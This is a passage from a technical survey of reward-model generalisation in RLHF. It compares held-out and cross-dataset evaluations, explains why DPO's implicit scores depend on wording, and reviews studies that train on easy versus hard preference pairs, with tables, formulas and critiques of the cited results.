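The bounds can't predict which rule a model will learn, so researchers have to test it on cases outside its training data. The results depend on what is new about those cases, which may be the prompts, the reviewers, the dataset, the wording of the answers, the level of difficulty, the subject or the activity. Most tests of reward models report pairwise accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the judge's preferred answer higher, and random guessing would get 50%.

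### Held-out pairs

Most commonly, developers use a held-out split, testing the model on pairs they kept back from the training dataset. A high score shows that the model has done more than memorise its training pairs. But the held-out pairs come from the same prompts, answer writers, reviewers and guidelines as the training pairs, so the model may have learned only patterns specific to that dataset.

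One such habit is choosing answers by their length. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longer answer wins in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, a dataset of harmlessness comparisons. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore be right on up to 66% of those pairs without detecting any harm. The same rule would do worse than guessing on UltraFeedback, where the longer answer wins 56% of the time.

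A small test set also makes accuracy estimates less precise. HelpSteer3, a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, has 915 test pairs, so a measured accuracy of 79% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. Many reported differences between training methods are smaller than that.

### Held-out reviewers

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward model could predict the choices of contractors whose labels were not in its training data. They split the contractors into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on data from four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had left each group out once.

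The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by contractors in the group left out. The paper's appendix swaps the two figures, which looks like a mistake, since it would mean that the models predicted the left-out contractors' choices better than those of the contractors they were trained on.

The average loss of 2.8 points is small, but it could hide a large loss on a few cases. The models might have been slightly worse on every kind of pair, or they might have been just as good on nine-tenths of the pairs and fallen from 70% to 42% on the rest. Such a fall is most likely on edge cases. The left-out contractors also belonged to the same workforce as the others, so the test doesn't measure how well the reward model would predict the judgments of people from another profession or country.

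Later researchers have questioned whether a reward model should predict an average reviewer at all, since the average can match nobody. *PEBS* (2026) traces part of the problem to people using a 0–100 rating scale in different ways. One alternative gives each reviewer a separate scoring rule built from shared parts. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a version called low-rank reward modelling, in which reviewer $n$ has the scoring rule

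$$r_n = w_n V$$

All reviewers share a set $V$ of $K$ basic scoring rules, and each reviewer $n$ has a list $w_n$ of $K$ weights. Once $V$ is fixed, adding a new reviewer requires estimating only $K$ weights, which takes very few comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's scoring rule from a handful of their choices included in its input.

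In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a reward model predicts the choices of people it has no data on. The newer methods need a few choices from each new person first, so their tests don't measure this. A developer can collect those choices from a known user, but not from everyone whose values a disputed answer might offend.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A stricter test is to train a reward model on one dataset and test it on another. Le and colleagues did this with three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Within each group, they trained on only one dataset and tested on all three.

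The datasets have different judges. People chose between two answers in Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless, and several annotators graded each pair in HelpSteer3. GPT-4 again judged the answers in UltraFeedback, while people working with AI marked the safer of two answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. RAIL's labels come from scores on several responsible-AI criteria, but the study's description doesn't identify the scorer.

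The main experiments train a larger model on a smaller model's labels. An appendix also reports how the larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, did when they learned from the original labels, which is closer to ordinary human review. These are their accuracies in per cent, with Llama first and Qwen second:

| Helpfulness: trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
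|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 / 71.3 | 67.8 / 65.4 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 / 63.0 | 71.3 / 69.7 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Harmlessness: trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
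| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

Scores are best compared within a column, because some datasets have more predictable labels than others. Llama trained on HelpSteer3 gets 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, but even Llama trained on Anthropic Helpful gets only 72.6% there. Measured from the 50% expected from guessing, training on HelpSteer3 produced about half the improvement on Anthropic Helpful that training on Anthropic Helpful itself did. On UltraFeedback, the same model achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on UltraFeedback.

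Across all 24 combinations, training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points. The average drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is misleadingly low because models trained on Anthropic Harmless or RAIL scored 3 to 7 points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Without those four comparisons, the average drop for harmlessness is 5.9 points.

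PKU-SafeRLHF was also the worst harmlessness dataset to learn from, lowering scores on the other two by about 8 to 10 points. The amount of data doesn't explain this, since RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs and carried over better. A learned preference for short answers, for example, could help explain why RAIL did well, because the shorter answer is usually the preferred one in all three harmlessness datasets, but Le and colleagues didn't test for this.

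Human labels had no obvious advantage over AI labels. Accuracy fell most, by 12 to 14 points, when models trained on HelpSteer3 were tested on Anthropic Helpful or the reverse, though both datasets contain human judgements. Models trained on GPT-4's judgements in UltraFeedback lost only 8 to 10 points on those two datasets. But the datasets also differ in other ways. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or word-pieces) in HelpSteer3, 275 in UltraFeedback and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, answer styles and labelling policies all changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of using human or AI judges, or show which change lowered accuracy.

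### Gain on the source and gain elsewhere

In their main experiments, Le and colleagues study the case where people can't judge the answers reliably and a weaker judge has to stand in for them. A small model, the weak teacher, learns from half of a dataset's original labels. It then labels the other half, and a larger model learns only from those labels. If the larger model ends up more accurate than its teacher, it has learned more than the teacher's mistakes.

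To separate improvement on the training dataset from improvement elsewhere, the study uses three measures. Let $S$ be the source dataset used in training and $T$ a different target dataset. $A_w(S,T)$ is the accuracy on $T$ of the weak teacher trained on $S$, and $A_m(S,T)$ is the accuracy of the larger model on the same pairs. The raw gain compares the two models on the source:

$$\text{WRG} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

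The out-of-distribution gain compares them on the unseen dataset:

$$\text{AOG} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

The net transfer score subtracts any ground that the larger model lost on the source:

$$\text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)$$

One comparison of the Qwen models uses HelpSteer3 as the source and UltraFeedback as the target. On HelpSteer3, the teacher scores 75.74% and the larger model 72.68%, a raw gain of −3.06 points. On UltraFeedback, they score 67.42% and 67.59%, a gain of 0.17. The net transfer score is 0.17 − 3.06 = −2.89, which is negative because the loss on HelpSteer3 outweighs the small gain on UltraFeedback.

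The weak labels account for only part of the shortfall. Qwen trained directly on UltraFeedback scores 77.43% on UltraFeedback, which is 9.84 points more than the model in the example. Qwen trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scores 71.88% on the same test. So 5.55 of the 9.84 points come from changing datasets, and 4.29 come from replacing the original labels with the teacher's. Averaged over all 24 combinations, the shortfall is 6.37 points, of which 5.22 remain with the original labels. Better judgements on the same cases would therefore recover less than a fifth of the average shortfall.

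Le and colleagues also propose a training method, ANCHOR, for keeping more of what the larger model knew beforehand. During training, ANCHOR compares the model's internal features for each answer with those of a frozen copy, and adds a penalty for moving away:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\, \overline{\|h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}}\|^2}$$

Here $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the final-layer features of the model and its copy, and the bar denotes an average over the answer's tokens and the entries of each feature list. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty resembles the drift penalty in reinforcement learning, but it applies to features rather than answer probabilities.

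ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall on unseen datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points. Nearly all of what remains is the 5.22-point shortfall that would also occur when training on the original labels. In the Qwen example, accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 67.59% to 72.11%, but on Anthropic Helpful the same model scored 56.82%, below both its weak teacher and an ordinary model trained on the teacher's labels.

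The evidence that features are the right thing to preserve is suggestive. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, a simpler penalty on changes to the model's parameters produced a larger gain than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback (9.03 points against 7.93) but a much smaller one on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19). Results also improved each time the researchers weakened ANCHOR's penalty, and they chose the weakest of the three settings they tried, so the best versions let the features change a fair amount. All the ANCHOR models learned from weak labels, so it is still unknown whether the method would help a reward model trained on human judgements.

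### Why DPO's implied score depends on wording

Those reward models are all explicit, meaning they have a separate output for the score, which DPO lacks. Earlier researchers noticed that DPO's implied scores tend to rank new answers less accurately. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the wording of the answers. They trained explicit and implied reward models from the same language models with the same pairs and the same loss, so only the way of computing the score differed.

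Suppose the features stay fixed and an explicit reward model takes one small training step on a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. The score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; \big\langle \phi(\bar x,\bar y),\; \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The angle brackets measure how well two lists of features line up. The new answer's score rises if its features line up better with the winner's than with the loser's. Language models tend to give similar features to sentences with similar meanings, so the score of a reworded version of the winner usually rises too.

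The change in the implied score also depends on which words the answers have in common. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the alternatives, and a synonym is often among the most likely alternatives. Training a model to say "Yes, I agree" can therefore make "Absolutely" less probable. Similarly, lowering the probability of the losing answer's words can raise the probability of other words with the same meaning.

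To isolate this effect, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and marked agreement as better throughout. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers replaced the answers with paraphrases, the explicit reward models still ranked 100% correctly, but the implied ones ranked only about 2% correctly, which means they almost always scored disagreement above agreement.

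They also prove a simplified version of the result. If the features stay fixed and every training answer is a single token, training never changes the difference between the implied scores of two tokens that were absent from the training answers. Both scores start at zero, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50% however long training continues. Im and Li had proved in a similar setting that DPO can generalise to new prompts, but their proof assumes the same answers in training and testing.

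Larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained them either on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's judgements, or on RewardMATH, a dataset of answers to mathematics problems. The average accuracies in per cent were:

| Test pairs | UltraFeedback, explicit | UltraFeedback, implied | RewardMATH, explicit | RewardMATH, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
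| Similar content, different wording | 66.5 | 60.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Different subject | 62.1 | 72.0 | 50.5 | 51.7 |

For UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 created the different wording by paraphrasing the test answers or translating them into French or Spanish. For RewardMATH, the different wording came from a second set of mathematics problems, on which the implied scores dropped from 97.2% to near the level of guessing.

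The bottom row shows the opposite pattern. After training on general chat, implied scores ranked mathematics and code answers about ten points more accurately than explicit scores did. Razin and colleagues do not explain why. The result means that implied scores are weaker only on rewording and on new pairs from the same source, and that a single out-of-distribution average could favour either method, depending on which tests it includes.

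They also ruled out another explanation, that implied scores are worse because a DPO model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implied reward model scored 99.3% on new networks, slightly more than the explicit one, but couldn't write a single correct route.

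### From ranking answers to writing them

A reward model's accuracy isn't enough to predict how the finished language model will behave, because the language model writes its own answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared finished models trained to summarise texts and follow instructions, using either supervised fine-tuning alone or reinforcement learning against a reward model. An AI judge rated the results. Reinforcement learning generalised better to new inputs than supervised fine-tuning alone, especially when the inputs differed more from the training data, but it made the answers less varied.

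The result is plausible because reinforcement learning also trains the model on prompts that no one has labelled. The loss of variety is a problem for edge cases, since a model that nearly always gives one kind of answer can't reflect a split among reviewers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, also describes good generalisation to new prompts alongside low variety, and notes that no one had yet comprehensively compared how the two methods change as models grow.

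A later theoretical paper, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), gives a condition for such generalisation. It analyses the whole process up to the finished language model, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the training data cover those features well enough, the upper bound on the gap between performance in training and on new cases shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. The coverage condition plays a similar role to connectivity in the accuracy bound, and adding examples won't satisfy it if they all leave out the same features.

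### Searching for disagreements

Fixed test sets have another weakness, which is that developers can tune their models to them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search a large pool of unlabelled answers for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most, and only then ask for a judgement. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, the method looks for the largest value of

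$$\Big|\big[s_A(x,y_1) - s_A(x,y_2)\big] - \big[s_B(x,y_1) - s_B(x,y_2)\big]\Big|$$

The two brackets are the margins that reward models $A$ and $B$ give to the same pair of answers. If $A$ prefers the first answer by 0.6 and $B$ prefers the second by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9.

Luo and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, rewrote them to make them harder and less familiar, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored the answers. For each of the 45 possible pairs of reward models, the researchers selected the ten cases where their scores disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each of these 450 cases. Judging every pair of answers would have taken 10,000 decisions.

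The top reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with Claude, the judge, in 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it does well on RewardBench 2, a standard test set. These percentages show how the models compare with each other, not their ordinary accuracy. When two reward models choose opposite answers, exactly one of them can agree with the judge, so the average for the ten models has to be close to 50% however good they all are (it is 49.9%). Claude sided against the last-placed model in most of its sharpest disagreements with the other nine, but that model may still rank most ordinary pairs correctly.

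These pairs are edge cases for reward models but apparently not for people. On 200 of the selected pairs, the majority choice of three language-processing researchers matched Claude's 94.5% of the time. This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that a reward model's uncertainty predicts human disagreement poorly. However, some of those majorities may have been two-to-one votes, and people with similar training may share preferences that other reviewers don't.

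One of the published examples shows how taste can affect which answer is judged better. The prompt asks what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth and that one animal's fall wouldn't make others follow. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer, and Claude preferred the more detailed one. The Skywork model's choice is a failure of generalisation only if the more detailed answer is better.

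Luo and colleagues also used the method to choose training cases. They fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of the contested pairs, with Claude's choices as labels, and its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. Scores rose by 7.1 points on questions with several equally good answers and by 4.5 on mathematics, but fell by 1.6 on safety and 5.4 on staying focused on the question. The experiment had no comparison model trained on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, so some or all of the gain may have come from more data.

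### Adapting to what the prompt asks for

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses "generalisation" in a different sense. It tests whether a reward model changes its ranking of the same answers when the prompt calls for a different style, and whether it keeps its ranking when only the prompt's wording changes.

Each test case in RMGAP starts with an ordinary prompt, for which language models write four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then writes a new prompt that makes it the most suitable of the four. In a case about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each case also includes two paraphrases of every new prompt. RMGAP has 1,097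 cases, with 4,388 answers and 13,164 prompts.

The way each case was built determined the correct choice, and no user expressed a preference. Two AI reviewers checked the material, a third AI model settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20% of the cases.

Zhou and Li evaluated 24 configurations of reward models. The best picked the right answer out of four 49.27% of the time. A reward model that applied one fixed standard regardless of the request would choose the same answer for all four requests and score exactly 25%. The best score is only about a third of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

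Qwen3-235B, which scored 49.27%, is a general-purpose language model that the researchers asked to rank all four answers at once. It gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt in only 16% of cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller dedicated reward model, was right almost as often, at 49.16%, and kept its ranking in 58% of cases. Of two models built on the same Llama base, the reward model with an explicit score again did better, picking the right answer 39% of the time, compared with 31% for the DPO model, whose score is implied.

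RMGAP's safety cases provide little evidence about refusals. They use only harmless prompts that sound alarming, and Zhou and Li removed any answer that contained a standard refusal. The cases therefore test how a reward model scores different answers to a safe question, but not whether it scores answering above refusing.

Four reward models appear in both this test and the search for disagreements. In RMGAP, the two newer Skywork models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, rank above URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. In the ranking by Luo and colleagues, the two newer models rank below the other two. A reward model can be good at following a stated style and still be wrong when it disagrees with other models about which of two general answers is better, so a claim that one model "generalises better" means little without the name of the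 test.

### Putting an inference into words

All these tests use a model's mistakes to infer what it has learned. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) try to state this directly, so that the person who made the choice can correct it. Their method addresses the problem in the pet question, where one vote fits several rules.

First, a language model lists reasons why someone might choose each option in many pairs, and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. For films these include emotional depth and humour. The method then finds a direction $v_k$ in the model's feature space for each dimension $k$. When a person chooses between options $a$ and $a'$, the projection

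$$u_k = v_k^\top\big(\phi(a) - \phi(a')\big)$$

shows how far the two options differ on that dimension. The person sees the dimensions with the largest differences as short statements about their tastes, and can keep, remove or change each one.

The researchers tested this on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices, and the model predicted each choice from the other 19. Restricting the model to the named dimensions, rather than to the same number of random directions, raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. So most of the benefit came from ruling out irrelevant explanations, before anyone had made corrections.

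Corrections had a less consistent effect. Letting people keep or remove the statements added another 4.5 points of accuracy for dilemmas, but the change for films was −0.7, which is indistinguishable from zero. Letting them choose a level for each dimension added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. People preferred the corrected summaries in every version, even the keep-or-remove version for films, which predicted their choices no better. The settings for the summaries differed slightly from those for the accuracy test, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, a reviewer's approval of a stated rule is weak evidence that the model will apply it correctly to the next case.

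The method's dimensions also captured less of the variation between options for answers written by language models, the kind of material that reward models judge, than for dilemmas and films (6% compared with about 15%). Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't study whether dimensions found in one domain work in another, so a reviewer who corrected the rule about animals couldn't be sure that the correction applied to the history student's question.

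## Experiments that train on easy or hard cases

Researchers can also keep the test fixed and change which reviewed cases go into training. This shows more directly than varying the test whether hard cases teach a model something that easy ones don't. The results conflict. Two research groups worked partly from the same dataset of preference pairs, but one recommends dropping the pairs that are hardest for a model, and the other recommends training almost entirely on them.

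### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues used DPO to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two public datasets of AI-labelled pairs. They measured each pair's difficulty by validation loss. Each model trained on all the pairs in random order, on all of them from easiest to hardest, or on only the easiest 50–60%. The models then answered 805 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, and the reward model ArmoRM compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. On both datasets, all four models did better when trained without the hardest pairs. Sorting the pairs made little difference, since the easy ones worked about as well in random order.

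Gao and colleagues then checked three possible causes of the harm, using Mistral-7B and the smaller dataset, which has about 7,000 pairs. To test whether wrong labels were one cause, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't help, but the test was crude, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would spoil three correct labels for each one it fixed. On the larger dataset, they reversed only the labels that ArmoRM classified as wrong, which raised win rates by less than a point.

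The fall in performance might also have come from a shift in the data, because a model that moves from easy pairs to a very different set of hard ones might forget what it learned earlier. But performance still fell when the researchers mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch. Raising or lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, did not prevent or delay the fall.

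Their own explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. To test it, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on a growing share of the pairs, starting with the easiest, and fitted a curve to each model's win rates. The curves peaked at 64% of the pairs for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. This trend is decent evidence for the capacity explanation, because a wrong label is just as wrong for a larger model, but larger models may also be less affected by a few wrong labels.

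The published examples suggest that capacity is only part of the explanation. In each of the three easiest pairs, the losing answer is gushing and full of giggles and stage directions. In one of the hardest pairs, about World Cup tickets, a gushing answer beat a plain "Yes", a label that Gao and colleagues consider wrong. A pair can therefore have a high validation loss because it contradicts the rest of the dataset, which would make it hard to predict with a model of any size.

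Gao and colleagues turned their finding into a training method, Selective DPO. A developer averages each pair's validation loss over three random splits of the dataset, then trains the final model on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest. On UltraFeedback, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B.

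However, all four models scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B scored 14.5% instead of 30.4%, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format, and the other three scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower. Math pairs tend to have a high validation loss, so the filter removes many of them. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral-7B back up to 28.6%.

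### Keeping only the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They use a separate DPO-trained model to compute the implied margin between the winner and loser of each pair, then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that DPO gives near ties more weight than pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so near ties change the model more.

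However, "smallest" includes negative numbers, so a pair whose recorded loser scores much higher than its winner is selected before a near tie. If the scoring model ranks at least a tenth of all pairs wrongly, every pair in the selected tenth is one of its mistakes. It probably does, because the implied scores that Razin and colleagues tested ranked about a third of new UltraFeedback pairs wrongly.

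The two methods also use the same measure, since Gao and colleagues' validation loss rises whenever the implied margin falls. Given the same scoring model, both methods would put the pairs in the same order, and Qi and colleagues would train on pairs that Gao and colleagues throw away.

Qi and colleagues first trained reward models with 2 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. People supplied the preferences in SHP, and mostly automated judges supplied them in the other three datasets. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent for the hardest tenth of the data, a random tenth and the full set, in that order:

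| Training data | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 63.4 / 51.6 / 60.4 | 80.6 / 77.0 / 79.1 | 55.3 / 55.9 / 56.2 | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 |
| Skywork | 77.9 / 64.3 / 68.9 | 84.5 / 77.8 / 80.1 | 61.4 / 63.4 / 83.5 | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.3 / 59.8 / 60.3 | 76.3 / 73.8 / 74.2 | 69.0 / 68.9 / 70.6 | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 71.0 / 69.4 / 71.3 | 82.2 / 79.1 / 80.8 | 69.9 / 75.6 / 77.2 | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 |

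Training on the hardest tenth gave a higher total score than training on a random tenth every time, though the full set did best on three of the four datasets. The gains came from safety and from Chat-Hard, which contains the trickier chat comparisons. Reasoning scores were lower, especially on Skywork, where they were 22 points below the full set's. Length explains only part of the advantage. The method tends to pick pairs with long answers, but training on the longest tenth of Skywork gave a total of 73.0%, closer to the random tenth's score than to the hardest tenth's.

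The evidence from language models is weaker. Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. After correction for length, training on the hardest tenth of the pairs beat training on a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on each dataset. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so these differences are notable only because they agree across datasets. On Skywork, the random tenth also beat the full set, 19.6% to 18.1%, so some of the hardest tenth's advantage over the full set came from using less data rather than from choosing hard pairs.

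Qi and colleagues' hardest tenth beats a baseline they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but the comparison doesn't settle the dispute. They describe the baseline as favouring wide margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Selective DPO works, and they kept a tenth of the pairs where Gao and colleagues kept half. Both groups also reported length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 results for UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues' hardest tenth matched the full set, at 18.4%, while Gao and colleagues' easiest half beat the full set by 6.7 points for Llama-3-8B and 12 points for Mistral-7B. The groups started from different models, but these results favour dropping the hardest pairs when the goal is better answers to ordinary prompts.

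### Clear pairs and ambiguous pairs

An implied margin reflects both how different two answers are in quality and how much the scoring model has learned. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to isolate the difference in quality by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. A pair is easy if the oracle scores the winner far above the loser. Training on easier pairs consistently gave better results in reward modelling, DPO and reinforcement learning, especially for smaller models. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset. The advantage remained when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates, so a developer might not need a perfect judge to benefit.

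The accuracy bound would suggest a result in this direction, provided that margins are also wide on the test cases. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues also favour pairs with a large difference in reward between the two answers.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, study pairs that are hard for a different reason. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, which crowd workers had labelled, and tracked its loss on each pair over repeated passes. Most pairs, which they call robust, had a low loss throughout. Non-robust pairs had a high loss, and the model usually ranked them wrongly. On ambiguous pairs, the loss swung from one pass to the next, and the model's predictions were close to guesses. The researchers read through the ambiguous pairs and found that people would also struggle to choose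 between the two responses in a number of them. The ambiguous group is therefore a closer match for edge cases than most groups selected by a model's loss or margin.

They then trained a new reward model on pairs from each group, optimised a language model against it, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference answers. On helpfulness, the language model from the robust pairs won 41% of comparisons and lost 22%, the one from the full dataset won 32% and lost 25%, and the one from the ambiguous pairs won 25% and lost 47%. On harmlessness, the model from the robust pairs won 64% and the one from the ambiguous pairs won 23%, but both lost 18%, so the model from the ambiguous pairs had more ties rather than more losses.

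The same researchers developed a filter in which two reward models train side by side and each chooses low-loss pairs for the other. Training also moves from clear pairs to close ones. With HH-RLHF's original labels, the filter dropped a fifth of each batch and raised accuracy on RewardBench from 66.5% to 77.6%. RewardBench draws on other sources, so the gain is evidence of transfer to new comparisons, not just a better fit to one dataset. When the researchers deliberately reversed 40% of the labels, a reward model that filtered pairs by its own loss scored 67.6%, against 74.4% for the paired models. It tended to keep the pairs that agreed with its existing errors. A developer who uses the current model to decide which cases are too hard to keep runs the same risk.

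### Pairs that help one model and harm another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measure a pair's value by its effect on other pairs. They use an influence function, which estimates how training on pair $d$ would change the loss on a separate validation set:

$$I(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta)^\top\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d)$$

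Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction of change in the parameters $\theta$ that would raise a loss fastest. If the gradients for the pair and the validation set point in similar directions, the product is positive, and a small training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss. The calculation resembles $K(x',x)$, which measures how much training on one prompt affects another.

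The researchers computed this number for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs in two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, then continued DPO on the lowest, middle or highest third. Training on the lowest third made the models worse at ranking new pairs. By the formula, the highest third should have worked best, but the loss on new pairs fell at first and then rose, because the models kept widening their margins on a few pairs while margins on many others shrank. Training on the middle third gave steady improvement. The test used only 300 pairs, all from UltraFeedback, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of case.

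Influence depends on the model's current parameters, and the researchers found that some pairs helped one model and harmed another. This can be consistent with the finding by Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues that models largely agree on which pairs are hard. Models could agree on the order of difficulty but differ in how hard a pair can be before it stops being useful, as the shares for the 3-billion and 14-billion models suggest. Gao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion model using a difficulty order computed by 3-billion models. It benefited, but less than from an order computed by models of its own size.

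The same study also tested a selection rule that needs less compute and no gradients. Training on the 50–64% of the data that this rule selected raised average win rates by 13.58% over training on all the data. Developers who use the rule have to repeat the selection for each new model.

### Earlier results on questions with right answers

Preference pairs have no objectively correct answers, so researchers can't easily tell whether a model has learned what it should from a hard pair. Several groups have instead used science, mathematics and reasoning questions with correct answers. Researchers can use these questions to test whether training at one level of difficulty carries over to another, although the questions aren't disputed or borderline.

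Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much a model loses if it learns only from easy questions. They define the supervision gap recovered as

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The measure compares a model's accuracy on hard test questions when it has learned from easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model gets 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the measure is 80%, because easy examples raised accuracy by 8 points and hard examples raised it by 10.

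Across four datasets and several definitions of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, easy examples usually recovered 70–100% of the gap. They recovered less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%. Training used only 8 or 10 examples in the prompt, or 160 for fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge the model already had rather than teaching it new skills.

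They also tested the effect of wrong labels, with labels on hard questions wrong twice as often as those on easy ones. Once the error rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones did. Human reviewers plausibly make more mistakes on hard cases, so this comparison is closer to real review than one with perfect labels.

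In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) divided competition mathematics problems into easy ones (levels 1–3) and hard ones (levels 4–5). Models that learned only from easy solutions scored 0.8 to 3.2 points lower on a mixed test than models that learned from every level. The researchers then trained reward models on the easy problems to check each step of a solution, and one version used steps that people had marked. These reward models still helped choose between solutions to hard problems, and the researchers conclude that judging answers carries over better than writing them. They avoided the supervision gap measure because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on everything.

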